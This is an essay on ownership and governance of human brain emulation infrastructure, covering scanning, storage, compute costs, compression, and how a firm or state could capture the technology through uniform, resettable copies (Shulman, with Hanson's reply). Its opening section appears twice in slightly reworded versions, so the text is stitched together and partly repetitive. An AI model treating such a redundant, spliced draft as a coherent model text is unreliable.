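# Ownership and governance designs that keep brain emulation infrastructure from capture

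## What it takes to scan, store and run a human brain emulation

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human being, and existing models of worms and flies don't meet that standard either. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that gave the idea its present technical form. The work would start with a scan, a stored record of one brain's structure. Engineers would turn the scan into a template, a finished, runnable file of that person, and start copies from the template. Each copy is one running instance, and its host is whoever operates the computers it runs on.

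Brain emulation infrastructure consists of scanning facilities, stored scans and templates, modelling software and hosting computers, and somebody will own each part. The technology would be captured if one firm, one state, or a faction acting without authority inside either could decide alone whose brain to scan, how many copies to run and for what work. Few people have worked on preventing this. In *Whole brain emulation*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working full time even on whether the technology deserves more effort. Most candidate governance designs are therefore borrowed by analogy from biobanks, telecoms, nuclear safeguards, company law and AI governance. Whether they transfer depends on physical facts such as how large each part is, what it costs and how easily somebody can copy it.

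### Simulating a person and emulating one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from emulation, which produces the same outputs by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions quite well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Control of scanning matters because building an emulation requires the brain itself, whereas anyone who has the diary can train the language model.

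A later web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), requires a model to cover at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume, follow an accurate wiring diagram down to single synapses (the junctions between neurons), include different cell types, and run on the timescale of individual electrical spikes. That minimum does not include learning. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, the project's lead, Maximilian Schons, sets a higher standard that adds hormones and other modulating systems, and wiring that changes with use. He says no existing model has all of these features.

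### Scanning

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves much of how they fire unknown, so Zanichelli and colleagues want to record the brain's activity before death, first to set the model's firing parameters and then to check the finished model. No one has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain. In people, researchers can record neurons only in clinical settings and only from tiny volumes of the brain.

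After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then remove it. The established way to scan it is to slice it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each one in an electron microscope. These images show shape but very little chemistry, so different receptor proteins, which change how a synapse behaves, can look identical. Expansion microscopy gets round this by soaking the tissue in a gel that swells to many times its original size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses and coloured antibodies can mark the proteins.

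A single-author memo from 2026 estimates what it would take to scan a human brain. An AI model helped with the estimates and wrote most of the appendices, so the figures are rough and deserve some discount. The plan is to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block spends four or five days in gel, water and stain and swells to between 16 and 24 times its original width, or roughly two centimetres on a side. The best existing pipeline of this type would need around 900,000 microscope-years for one brain. With the same preparation and optics some 56 times faster, 16,000 microscopes could finish the scan in a year. Those optics exist but do not yet resolve enough detail for tracing. Parts for the microscopes would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and the laboratory would need 1,000 to 2,000 staff. Electron microscopy would take about 190,000 microscope-years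 and cost something like $100 billion.

The survey team's three-page digest, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), also gives a budget of $100 billion for a human wiring diagram, or roughly a dollar per neuron. Much of the gap between this and the memo's low figure exists because the low figure assumes unproven optics and leaves out tracing. At either figure, the operator would be running a large factory. A private research institute could map a fly brain, but the plausible owners of a human-scale facility are a very rich firm, a state, or the kind of CERN-scale coalition suggested in the digest, at $10 billion and up.

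No one can be scanned this way and live, because fixing stops the chemistry that keeps cells alive and slicing cuts the brain apart. Methods that spare the patient fall far short. Functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, while tracing needs about 15 nanometres, and two-photon microscopes reach only about a millimetre into tissue. The memo expresses doubt that even a superhuman AI would find a way round this, because petabytes of information would have to leave the living brain through some channel that does not damage it. Each brain can therefore be scanned only once, and if the team does not stain for a protein that later turns out to matter, it cannot collect that data afterwards. The person also consents only once, before the scan, and cannot later object to what the holder does. Copies might object, but the host can switch them off.

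Raw images of a human brain would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes by Zanichelli and colleagues' later estimate (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Storing them in the cloud for a year would cost around $2.4 billion even after hundredfold compression, according to the memo. Once software has extracted the wiring, the useful data take up only a few petabytes, which would fit on a few hundred ordinary hard disks. An operator can reuse that file indefinitely, building a template from it and starting copies as often as the computers allow, each waking in the same state. A thief or a disloyal employee would therefore need the disks but not the scanning facility.

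### Tracing the wiring and fitting the rules

Tracing software follows each neuron from image to image, and people then correct its mistakes. Correction used to be by far the largest task, and took 33 person-years for the female fly brain. In the best-known cubic millimetre of human cortex, reviewers have fully corrected only 104 of about 16,000 identified cells. At their speed of over three and a half hours per neuron, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. The price per neuron has still fallen steeply, from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Google Research's PATHFINDER, which Asimov Press describes as correcting about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, should lower it further. Google also supplied the computer scientists for the newest fly map, so one large firm already has a strong position at this stage.

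The rules by which neurons act and change are harder to work out. Textbook biophysics covers what neurons do over milliseconds. But over hours and days, synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish through molecular processes that nobody can yet watch at the right scale, because the methods that resolve a synapse destroy it. Most models keep connections fixed, and an emulation built that way might hold a conversation but would not remember it later.

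Even in the worm, the wiring diagram is an unreliable guide to how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured signalling between 23,433 pairs of them. Signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict, because some chemical messages bypass the synapses.

The memo's proposed approach to the problem is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to read their molecular state. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. The memo suggests that slightly wrong rules would produce a person who resembles the original on a long course of drugs, with altered moods and learning.

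Individuals differ mostly in wiring and much less in these rules, so the field would plausibly pay for the rules about once. A university consortium, a start-up or an AI company could do that. Whoever holds a working set could license it to everyone who has a scan, or refuse to.

### What existing models can do

Zanichelli and colleagues report about ten complete wiring diagrams for the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and complete diagrams for the fruit fly. In 2025 researchers were tracing the zebrafish larva's neurons. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human reconstruction covers 0.00007 per cent of the brain.

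The newest complete map, Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, covers every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly. It was published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, while The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives more synapses and fewer neurons. Janelia and Google released the data under an open licence. Within days a developer had connected a simulation of the whole network to the video game *Doom*, feeding the picture to the fly's visual neurons and turning the network's activity into movement and gunfire. The developer chose which cells triggered shooting, so the simulated fly was not itself playing the game. The project still shows how little control remains over a map once it is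 published, and the same would be true of a human scan released openly.

Among animals, brain emulation has advanced furthest in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated over 127,000 fly neurons using the real wiring, very simple model neurons and one adjustable number, the overall strength of a synapse. Their model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, most of them about feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems attached that model to a simulated body. Its chief executive announced the result as an upload in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and claimed 91 per cent "behavior accuracy". That figure looks like the one from 2024, which measured the accuracy of circuits without a body. Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 survey, declares there that he holds equity in Eon.

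Critics soon challenged the claim. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, complained in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* that the demonstration had bypassed scientific checking. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a forum analysis, asked whether the model showed any known signature of a fly's working memory, such as the pattern of activity that tracks which way the head points. About two weeks after the announcement, a preprint described a network built on a worm's wiring that steered a fly's body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can be made to do that, convincing movement is poor evidence that the wiring is right. The field has no agreed test for an emulation, and any law that takes effect when someone builds the first one will need such a test.

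Computing capacity for human-scale simulation is arriving before the brain data needed for emulation. In 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real-time speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same number of neurons, with 100 trillion synapses, on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of a supercomputer at the state-run centre in Shenzhen. Both groups inferred the wiring from MRI, which cannot resolve individual neurons. *CerebroSim* demonstrates computing capacity and does not emulate a particular person's brain. Its synapses stay fixed because the team judged the biological evidence too thin to model learning.

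Forecasts for human brain emulation vary with what people count as an emulation. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research non-profit, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect emulations of the fly and zebrafish larva in three to eight years and of a human in a few decades. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a "functional digital twin" of the human brain twenty years away. Schons thinks it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer.

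### What a copy costs to run

The memo's figures for computing requirements come from the detailed reference model in the 2025 survey. Each of the brain's 86 billion neurons needs about 3.45 million arithmetic operations a second, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁷. Each of its 170 trillion synapses needs 8 operations at each of 10,000 time steps a second, for a total of 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Synapses therefore account for 98 per cent of the operations. A program that updated every synapse at every step would need 400,000 to a million H100-class chips (the H100 was Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and is the usual unit for counting such hardware).

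Most of that computation is wasted, since neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 10 to 50. Memory then becomes the constraint, because every synapse has to stay in fast memory even when idle. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the roughly 3.5 petabytes that a brain with working plasticity needs takes about 40,000 of them. Deleting the weakest synapses would reduce that number, but nobody has tested how much deletion a detailed brain model can tolerate.

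| Share of weak synapses deleted | Memory per copy | H100-class chips per copy | Cost per hour | Copies if every AI chip in the world ran them, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| Aggressive | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |

These figures come from the memo and are based on $2 per chip-hour and a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The middle row is the memo's central estimate, which already relies on the untested deletion. About 20 copies could run on one per cent of the world's AI chips. They would think at roughly human speed, perhaps five times faster at best, because all the chips have to synchronise at every step.

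Hosting an emulation on this scale takes tens of thousands of fast chips in one place, with very good connections between them. Today only the large cloud and AI companies and some national computing centres own such systems. As long as copies stay this expensive, a regulator could at least list the buildings where one might be running.

### Compressed copies

That list gets much longer if engineers can shrink the model. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of computing, collects estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The estimates use a loose definition, so a computer that matched them might not reproduce a mind. If an emulation could run within that range and fit in the chips' memory, one copy would need 15 to 1,500 H100s, at the memo's figure of 67 trillion operations a second per chip. It would cost $30 to $3,000 an hour, and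 the chips of late 2026 could run roughly 27,000 to 2.7 million copies instead of a few thousand. These figures are arithmetic on other people's ranges, not a forecast.

The compression that works at human scale today would not help to emulate a particular person. Feng and colleagues cut their memory use to about a fifth, in tests on a small part of the brain, by regenerating each synapse from a random seed when it is needed to process a spike, instead of storing it. They can do this because their wiring is drawn at random from statistical rules. A real person's wiring can't be regenerated from a seed, so it would have to be stored.

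One of two other routes is to remove the parts of a model that a given behaviour does not need. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of the trade-off between computation and fidelity in fly models, treats the wiring diagram as a record of what is possible, which is more than any one task requires. It cites a group that pruned a simulated fly down to a minimal circuit for walking. Its results hold only for the simulator, behaviour and test that the researchers chose, and a circuit that is enough for walking falls far short of emulating that particular fly.

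The other route is distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate all or part of the full emulation. According to the memo, a few seconds of behaviour could probably be distilled fairly cheaply, but it is much less certain that this would work for months or years, over which memories and beliefs shift. Producing the training data might require running the emulated person through years of experience. It is also unclear what the result would be, since a network trained to match outputs starts to resemble the diary model. Its owner would still have strong commercial reasons to call it the person.

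Compression would also let more people host emulations. Someone with a large computer would have to compress an emulation only once, and afterwards anyone with a few racks of chips could run it. Rules that depend on emulations being huge and conspicuous would then stop working.

### The case that emulations come too late

The memo mainly asks whether emulations could make the arrival of general AI safer, meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people do for a living. It concludes that they very probably could not, partly because of timing. It predicts general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, while human emulation is decades away at current funding. An advanced AI could take over the tracing and design the experiments, but it would still have to wait one to three months for cultured neurons to mature and rehearse on a mouse first. Getting from general AI to the first human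 emulation would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year.

An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run and works at one to five times human speed does an hour of human work for $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A language model can write a short memo for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours at these rates. Even a compressed emulation would keep the brain's inefficiencies, and an AI built for the purpose would do the same work better.

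If general AI does come that soon, I find the timing argument hard to dispute, given the roadmaps above. The price argument is strong when emulations are compared with AI but weaker when they are compared with human workers, because at the low end of the compressed range an emulated hour costs less than a professional's. But the memo doesn't settle whether anyone should govern emulations, because it explicitly leaves out whether they would have moral status and what new harms they might bring.

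## What it takes to scan, store and run a human brain emulation

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human being, and the existing models of worms and flies also fall short. The idea took its present technical shape in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for it. Engineers would start with a scan, the stored record of one brain's structure, and turn it into a template, a finished, runnable file of one person. They would then start copies from the template. Each copy is one running instance, and its host is whoever operates the computers it runs on.

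Emulation infrastructure consists of scanning facilities, stored scans and templates, modelling software and hosting computers, and somebody will own each part. The technology is captured if one firm, one state, or a faction inside either (a group acting together without authority from the whole) can decide alone whose brain to scan, how many copies to run and for what work. Few people have worked on preventing this. In its short profile *Whole brain emulation*, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours said it knew of nobody working full time even on whether the technology deserves more effort. Most candidate designs for governing it are therefore adapted from biobanks, telecoms, nuclear safeguards, company law and AI governance. Whether they transfer depends on factors such as how large each part of the infrastructure is, what it costs and how easily somebody can copy it.

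### Simulating a person and emulating one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation, which people often confuse. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions quite well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Anyone with the diary can build the imitation, but building an emulation requires the brain itself, which is why control of scanning matters.

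A later web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), sets minimum requirements for the model. It must cover at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume, follow an accurate wiring diagram down to single synapses (the junctions between neurons), include different cell types, and run on the timescale of individual electrical spikes. It does not have to learn. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay for Asimov Press, project lead Maximilian Schons also wants the model to include hormones and other modulating systems, and wiring that changes with use. He adds that no existing model has all these features.

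### Scanning

Ideally, emulating a person's brain would begin with recordings made while they are alive. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves much of how they fire unknown, so Zanichelli and colleagues want to use recordings from the living brain to set how the model's neurons fire and then to check the finished model. No one has yet recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal. In people, researchers can record only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes of the brain.

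After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals that preserve its structure, then remove it. The established method is to slice it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each one in an electron microscope. These images show shape but very little chemistry, so synapses that behave differently because of their receptor proteins can look identical. Expansion microscopy can tell them apart. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that expands it to many times its original size, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and mark the proteins with coloured antibodies.

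The estimates here for scanning a human brain come from a 2026 memo by one author. An AI model helped with the estimates and wrote most of the appendices, so the figures are rough and deserve some discount. The plan is to cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block spends four or five days in gel, water and stain and swells to between 16 and 24 times its width, ending up roughly two centimetres on a side. The best existing pipeline of this type would need around 900,000 microscope-years for one brain. The memo's plan would need 16,000 microscopes for a one-year scan, because it pairs the same preparation with optics some 56 times faster. Those optics exist but do not yet resolve enough detail for tracing. Microscope parts would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and the laboratory would need 1,000 to 2,000 staff. Electron microscopy would take about 190,000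 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion.

The survey team's three-page digest, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), also gives $100 billion as the budget for a human wiring diagram, or roughly a dollar per neuron. Much of the gap between that and the memo's low figure probably comes from the unproven optics and from the low figure's omission of tracing. Either way, the operator would be running a large factory. A private research institute and Google produced the fly's wiring diagram together, but the plausible owners of a human project are a very rich firm, a state, or the kind of CERN-scale coalition envisaged in the digest at $10 billion and up.

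No one can survive this process, because fixing stops the chemistry that keeps cells alive and slicing destroys the tissue. Methods that spare the patient are too coarse or too shallow: functional MRI resolves about 100 micrometres, while tracing needs about 15 nanometres, and two-photon microscopes reach only about a millimetre into tissue. According to the memo, even a superhuman AI would probably not find a way round this, because petabytes of information would have to leave the living brain through some channel that does not damage it. Each brain can therefore be scanned only once, and if the team did not stain for a protein that later turns out to matter, that information is lost. The person also consents only once, before the scan, and cannot later object to what the holder does with it. Copies might object, but the host can switch them off.

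Zanichelli and colleagues later estimated that raw images of a human brain would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The memo's estimate for a year of cloud storage is around $2.4 billion, even after hundredfold compression. Once software has extracted the wiring, the useful data is only a few petabytes, which would fit on a few hundred ordinary hard disks. An operator can build a template from that file and start copies as often as the computers allow, each waking in the same state. To do the same, a thief or disloyal employee would need the disks but not the scanning facility.

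### Tracing the wiring and fitting the rules

Tracing software follows each neuron from image to image, and people then correct its mistakes. Correction used to take far more work than anything else. The female fly brain required 33 person-years of correction. In the largest human sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex, reviewers had fully corrected only 104 of some 16,000 identified cells by 2025. At their pace of over three and a half hours per neuron, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours. The cost has still fallen steeply, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Google Research's PATHFINDER, which can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour according to Asimov Press, should reduce it further. Google also supplied the computer scientists for the newest fly map, so one large firm already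 has a strong position at this stage.

The rules by which neurons act and change are harder to work out. Their behavior over milliseconds is well understood biophysics. Over hours and days, synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear through molecular processes that nobody can yet watch at the right scale, because the methods that resolve a synapse destroy it. Most models leave these changes out and keep connections fixed. An emulation built this way might hold a conversation but would not remember it later.

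Even in the worm, wiring is an unreliable guide to how signals travel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because some chemical messages bypass the synapses.

The memo proposes tackling the problem by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and destroying them at set times to read their molecular state. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. The memo suggests that slightly wrong rules would produce someone who resembles the original on a long course of drugs, with altered moods and learning.

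People's brains differ mostly in wiring and much less in the rules that govern how neurons and synapses behave, so the field would plausibly have to pay to work out those rules only about once. A university consortium, a start-up or an AI company could do it. Whoever holds a working set of rules could license it to everyone who has a scan, or refuse to.

### What existing models can do

Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete wiring diagrams for the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and complete ones for the fruit fly. The zebrafish larva's wiring was being traced in 2025. The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre and contains about 120,000 neurons. The largest for humans covers 0.00007 per cent of a brain.

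The newest complete map, Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, covers every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly and was published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, while The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports more synapses and fewer neurons. The data carry an open licence, and within days a developer had connected a simulation of the whole network to the video game *Doom*, feeding the picture to the fly's visual neurons and turning the network's activity into movement and gunfire. A human decided which cells meant "shoot", so the simulated fly was not itself playing the game. The project shows how little control remains over a map once it is published, and the same would be true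 of a human scan released openly.

Of the animal brain models, the fly model has attracted the boldest claims. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated over 127,000 neurons using the real wiring, very simple model neurons and a single adjustable number, the overall strength of a synapse. Their model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, in work centred on the circuits for feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems attached that model to a simulated body, and its chief executive declared the fly uploaded. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed 91 per cent "behavior accuracy", which appears to be the 2024 figure for circuits without a body. Shiu, also a co-author of the 2025 survey, declares there that he holds equity in Eon.

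Other people in the field objected quickly. Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, complained in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* that viral claims of this kind bypass scientific checking. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a forum analysis, asked whether the model showed any known signature of a fly's working memory, such as the pattern of activity that tracks which way the head points. A preprint released about two weeks after the announcement, and covered in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, described a network based on a worm's wiring that steered a fly's body. If a worm's wiring can do that, convincing movement is poor evidence that a model's wiring is right. The field has no agreed test for an emulation, and any law that takes effect when someone builds the first emulation will need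 one.

At human scale, computing capacity is well ahead of the available brain data. In 2024, a group at Fudan University ran 86 billion model neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real-time speed. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of a supercomputer at the national centre in Shenzhen to simulate the same number of neurons with 100 trillion synapses. Both groups inferred the wiring from MRI, which cannot resolve individual neurons. The synapses in *CerebroSim* never change, because the team judged the biological evidence too thin to model learning. The simulation demonstrates computing capacity and does not emulate any particular person's mind.

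Forecasts for human brain emulation vary with what people count as an emulation. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research non-profit, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect emulations of the fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human in a few decades. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a "functional digital twin" of the human brain twenty years away. Schons thinks it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer.

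### What a copy costs to run

The memo's estimate starts from a reference model in the 2025 survey. Each of 86 billion neurons needs about 3.45 million arithmetic operations a second, or 3 × 10¹⁷ in all. Each of 170 trillion synapses needs 8 operations at each of 10,000 time steps a second, or 1.4 × 10¹⁹ a second in all. Synapses therefore account for 98 per cent of the operations. A program that updated every synapse at every step would need 400,000 to a million chips comparable to the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

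Most of that computation is unnecessary because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second. If the program processes a synapse only when a spike arrives, the arithmetic shrinks by a factor of 10 to 50. Memory then becomes the constraint, because every synapse must stay in fast memory even when it is inactive. A brain with working plasticity needs roughly 3.5 petabytes, which would take about 40,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Deleting the weakest synapses would reduce that number, but nobody has tested how many a detailed brain model can lose and still work.

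| Deletion of weak synapses | Memory per copy | H100-class chips per copy | Cost per hour | Copies if every AI chip in the world ran them, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| Aggressive | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |

These figures come from the memo and are based on a price of $2 per chip-hour and a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The middle row is the memo's central estimate, which already relies on the untested deletion. If emulations got one per cent of the world's AI chips, about 20 copies could run. They would think at roughly human speed, perhaps five times faster at best, because all the chips have to synchronise at every step.

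Few organisations can host an emulation at this scale, because it takes tens of thousands of fast chips in one place with very good connections between them. Today, only the large cloud and AI companies and some national computing centres have such hardware. As long as copies stay this expensive, a regulator could at least list the buildings where one might be running.

### Compressed copies

That list gets much longer if engineers can shrink the model. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the material limits of computation, collects estimates of how much computing a brain does, which run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The range is rough, and matching it would not necessarily reproduce a mind. If an emulation could run within that range, one copy would need between 15 and 1,500 H100 chips, using the memo's figure of 67 trillion operations a second per chip and assuming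 the copy also fitted into their memory. It would cost $30 to $3,000 an hour, and the chips of late 2026 could run between 27,000 and 2.7 million copies, compared with a few thousand without the smaller model. These figures are arithmetic on other people's estimates, not a forecast.

Feng and colleagues' human-scale brain simulation saves memory by not storing synapses. The program regenerates each one from a random seed when a spike has to be delivered, which cut memory use to about a fifth in tests on a small part of the brain. This works because the simulated wiring is drawn at random from statistical rules. It would not help emulate a real person, whose particular wiring cannot be regenerated from a seed.

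Pruning is more promising. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of the trade-off between computation and fidelity in fly models, treats the wiring diagram as a record of what is possible, which is more than any one task requires. It cites a group that cut a simulated fly down to a minimal circuit for walking, though that circuit is far from enough to emulate the individual fly. *ApproxBrain*'s own results hold only for the simulator, behaviour and test its researchers chose.

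Engineers could also train a smaller neural network to imitate all or part of the full emulation, a process called distillation. The memo's guess is that distilling a few seconds of behaviour would take fairly little compute, but this is much less certain for months or years, over which memories and beliefs shift. Producing the training data might mean running the emulated person through years of experience. It is also unclear whether the result would still be the person, since a network trained to match outputs is closer to the diary model. Its owner would have strong commercial reasons to keep calling it the person anyway.

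Compression would also change who can host an emulation. Someone with a large computer has to compress it once, and then anyone with enough chips for the smaller model can run it, which at the low end means a couple of servers. Rules that rely on emulations being large and easy to notice would stop working at about that point.

### The case that emulations come too late

The memo mainly examines whether emulations could make the arrival of general AI (AI that can do most of the thinking people do for a living) safer, and concludes that they very probably could not. This is partly because of timing. The memo predicts general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, while human emulation is decades away at current funding. An advanced AI could take over the tracing and design the experiments, but it could not speed up cultured neurons, which need one to three months to mature, and skipping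 the rehearsal on a mouse would be rash. The first human emulation would come about six months after general AI if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year after.

An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run and works at one to five times human speed would do an hour of human work for $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A language model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would spend several hours on it. Even a compressed emulation would keep the brain's inefficiencies, and the author expects purpose-built AI to do the same work better.

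If general AI comes that soon, the timing is hard to dispute on the roadmaps above. The price argument is strong when emulations are compared with AI but weaker when the comparison is with human workers, because at the low end of the compressed range an emulated hour costs less than a professional's. The question is narrower than whether anyone should govern emulations, because the memo expressly leaves out whether they would have moral status and what new harms they might bring.

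A mass workforce of copies that undercuts everyone's wages looks unlikely at anything near these prices, and if copies do become cheap, AI will probably have undercut wages first. Other worries do not depend on price. The author concedes that emulations are worth having only where the job needs a human, and perhaps one specific human with that person's identity and values. A captor could have the same need. A government after a dissident's memories, or a ruler who wants himself in every senior post, would not accept a cheaper language model instead, and even 20 copies would be very useful to them. Mistreating copies is also no more acceptable when there are few of them. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility of artificial sentience, and adds that digital people who neither die nor age could fix a society's values in place for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government.

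The sceptical case also assumes that AI development continues. If it stalls, or governments halt it, emulations regain much of their importance. The author estimates about a 1 per cent chance that a moratorium holds and emulations are useful, but this is a personal guess calculated by multiplying several others.

Brain emulation could be harder to govern if it arrives late. If advanced AI compresses decades of work into a year or so, legislators would have only that year to write the rules. By then AI would have replaced many of the specialists who might have refused the work or talked about it, though inspectors could still look for the thousands of microscopes. A scan made when running a copy costs $40,000 an hour will be just as usable when it costs $40, so rules about who may hold scans are needed well before copies are cheap.

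## How a firm, a faction or a state could take control, and how to test a design against it

Rulers and chief executives have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) explains how emulations could remove that obstacle. The paper is a seven-page sketch, but it deals with emulations directly, whereas most later work on using software to seize power is about AI and applies only by analogy.

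### An army of one person

Every copy started from a saved emulation has the same motives and loyalties at first, so whoever holds the file can find out how the copies will behave before relying on them. The holder can start a few copies, give them psychological tests, put them in staged situations such as a fake bribe, and monitor the software as it runs. An employer can do some of this with human staff, but an employee who sees through one test will be on guard for the next. With an emulation, the tester can delete the copy and start a new one that doesn't remember the test.

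Once a file passes, the holder can run as many copies as the computers allow. The copies would have different experiences and might come to disagree with the holder or each other. Shulman's solution is to replace each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that its values have no time to drift. Billions of such copies could "staff an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", perhaps with one copy to watch each of the other residents.

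Shulman assumes the copies would consent to deletion, and he calls a group of copies willing to be deleted for a shared aim a superorganism. Some people would see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, provided a copy from earlier that evening carries on. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if their body is destroyed and an identical one is built elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. But a host can delete copies without their consent, so consent mostly affects how well they work when they know they will be deleted.

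Shulman also expects competition to spread the practice. A host could save a worker at her most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, which might raise output severalfold. If wages fell to about the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let such groups crowd out emulations that wanted to go on living. A country that banned the practice might fall behind one that allowed it, so he doubts that national rules would last without some form of global governance.

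The same ability could also protect people. Shulman thinks uniform copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Two states that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams into each other's territory, where each inspector could raise the alarm independently. The teams' messages would be short and public to prevent coded communication, and regular resets would stop inspectors from carrying military secrets home. Shulman advises selecting and testing the first emulations for good character, so it matters a great deal who selects them.

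### What Hanson disputes

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that Shulman overrates what shared values can achieve. Teams and firms share values to a fair degree and nations much less, and Hanson takes this as a sign that uniformity gets harder to maintain as groups grow. People who want exactly the same things can still coordinate badly. Resetting everyone to one saved state also wastes learning, because copies adapt to different jobs and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. Property rights and contracts, he argues, would deliver most of the gains at lower cost, and a copy could even agree to the terms of its life before that life starts. Hanson concludes that emulation organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, but would not span the world.

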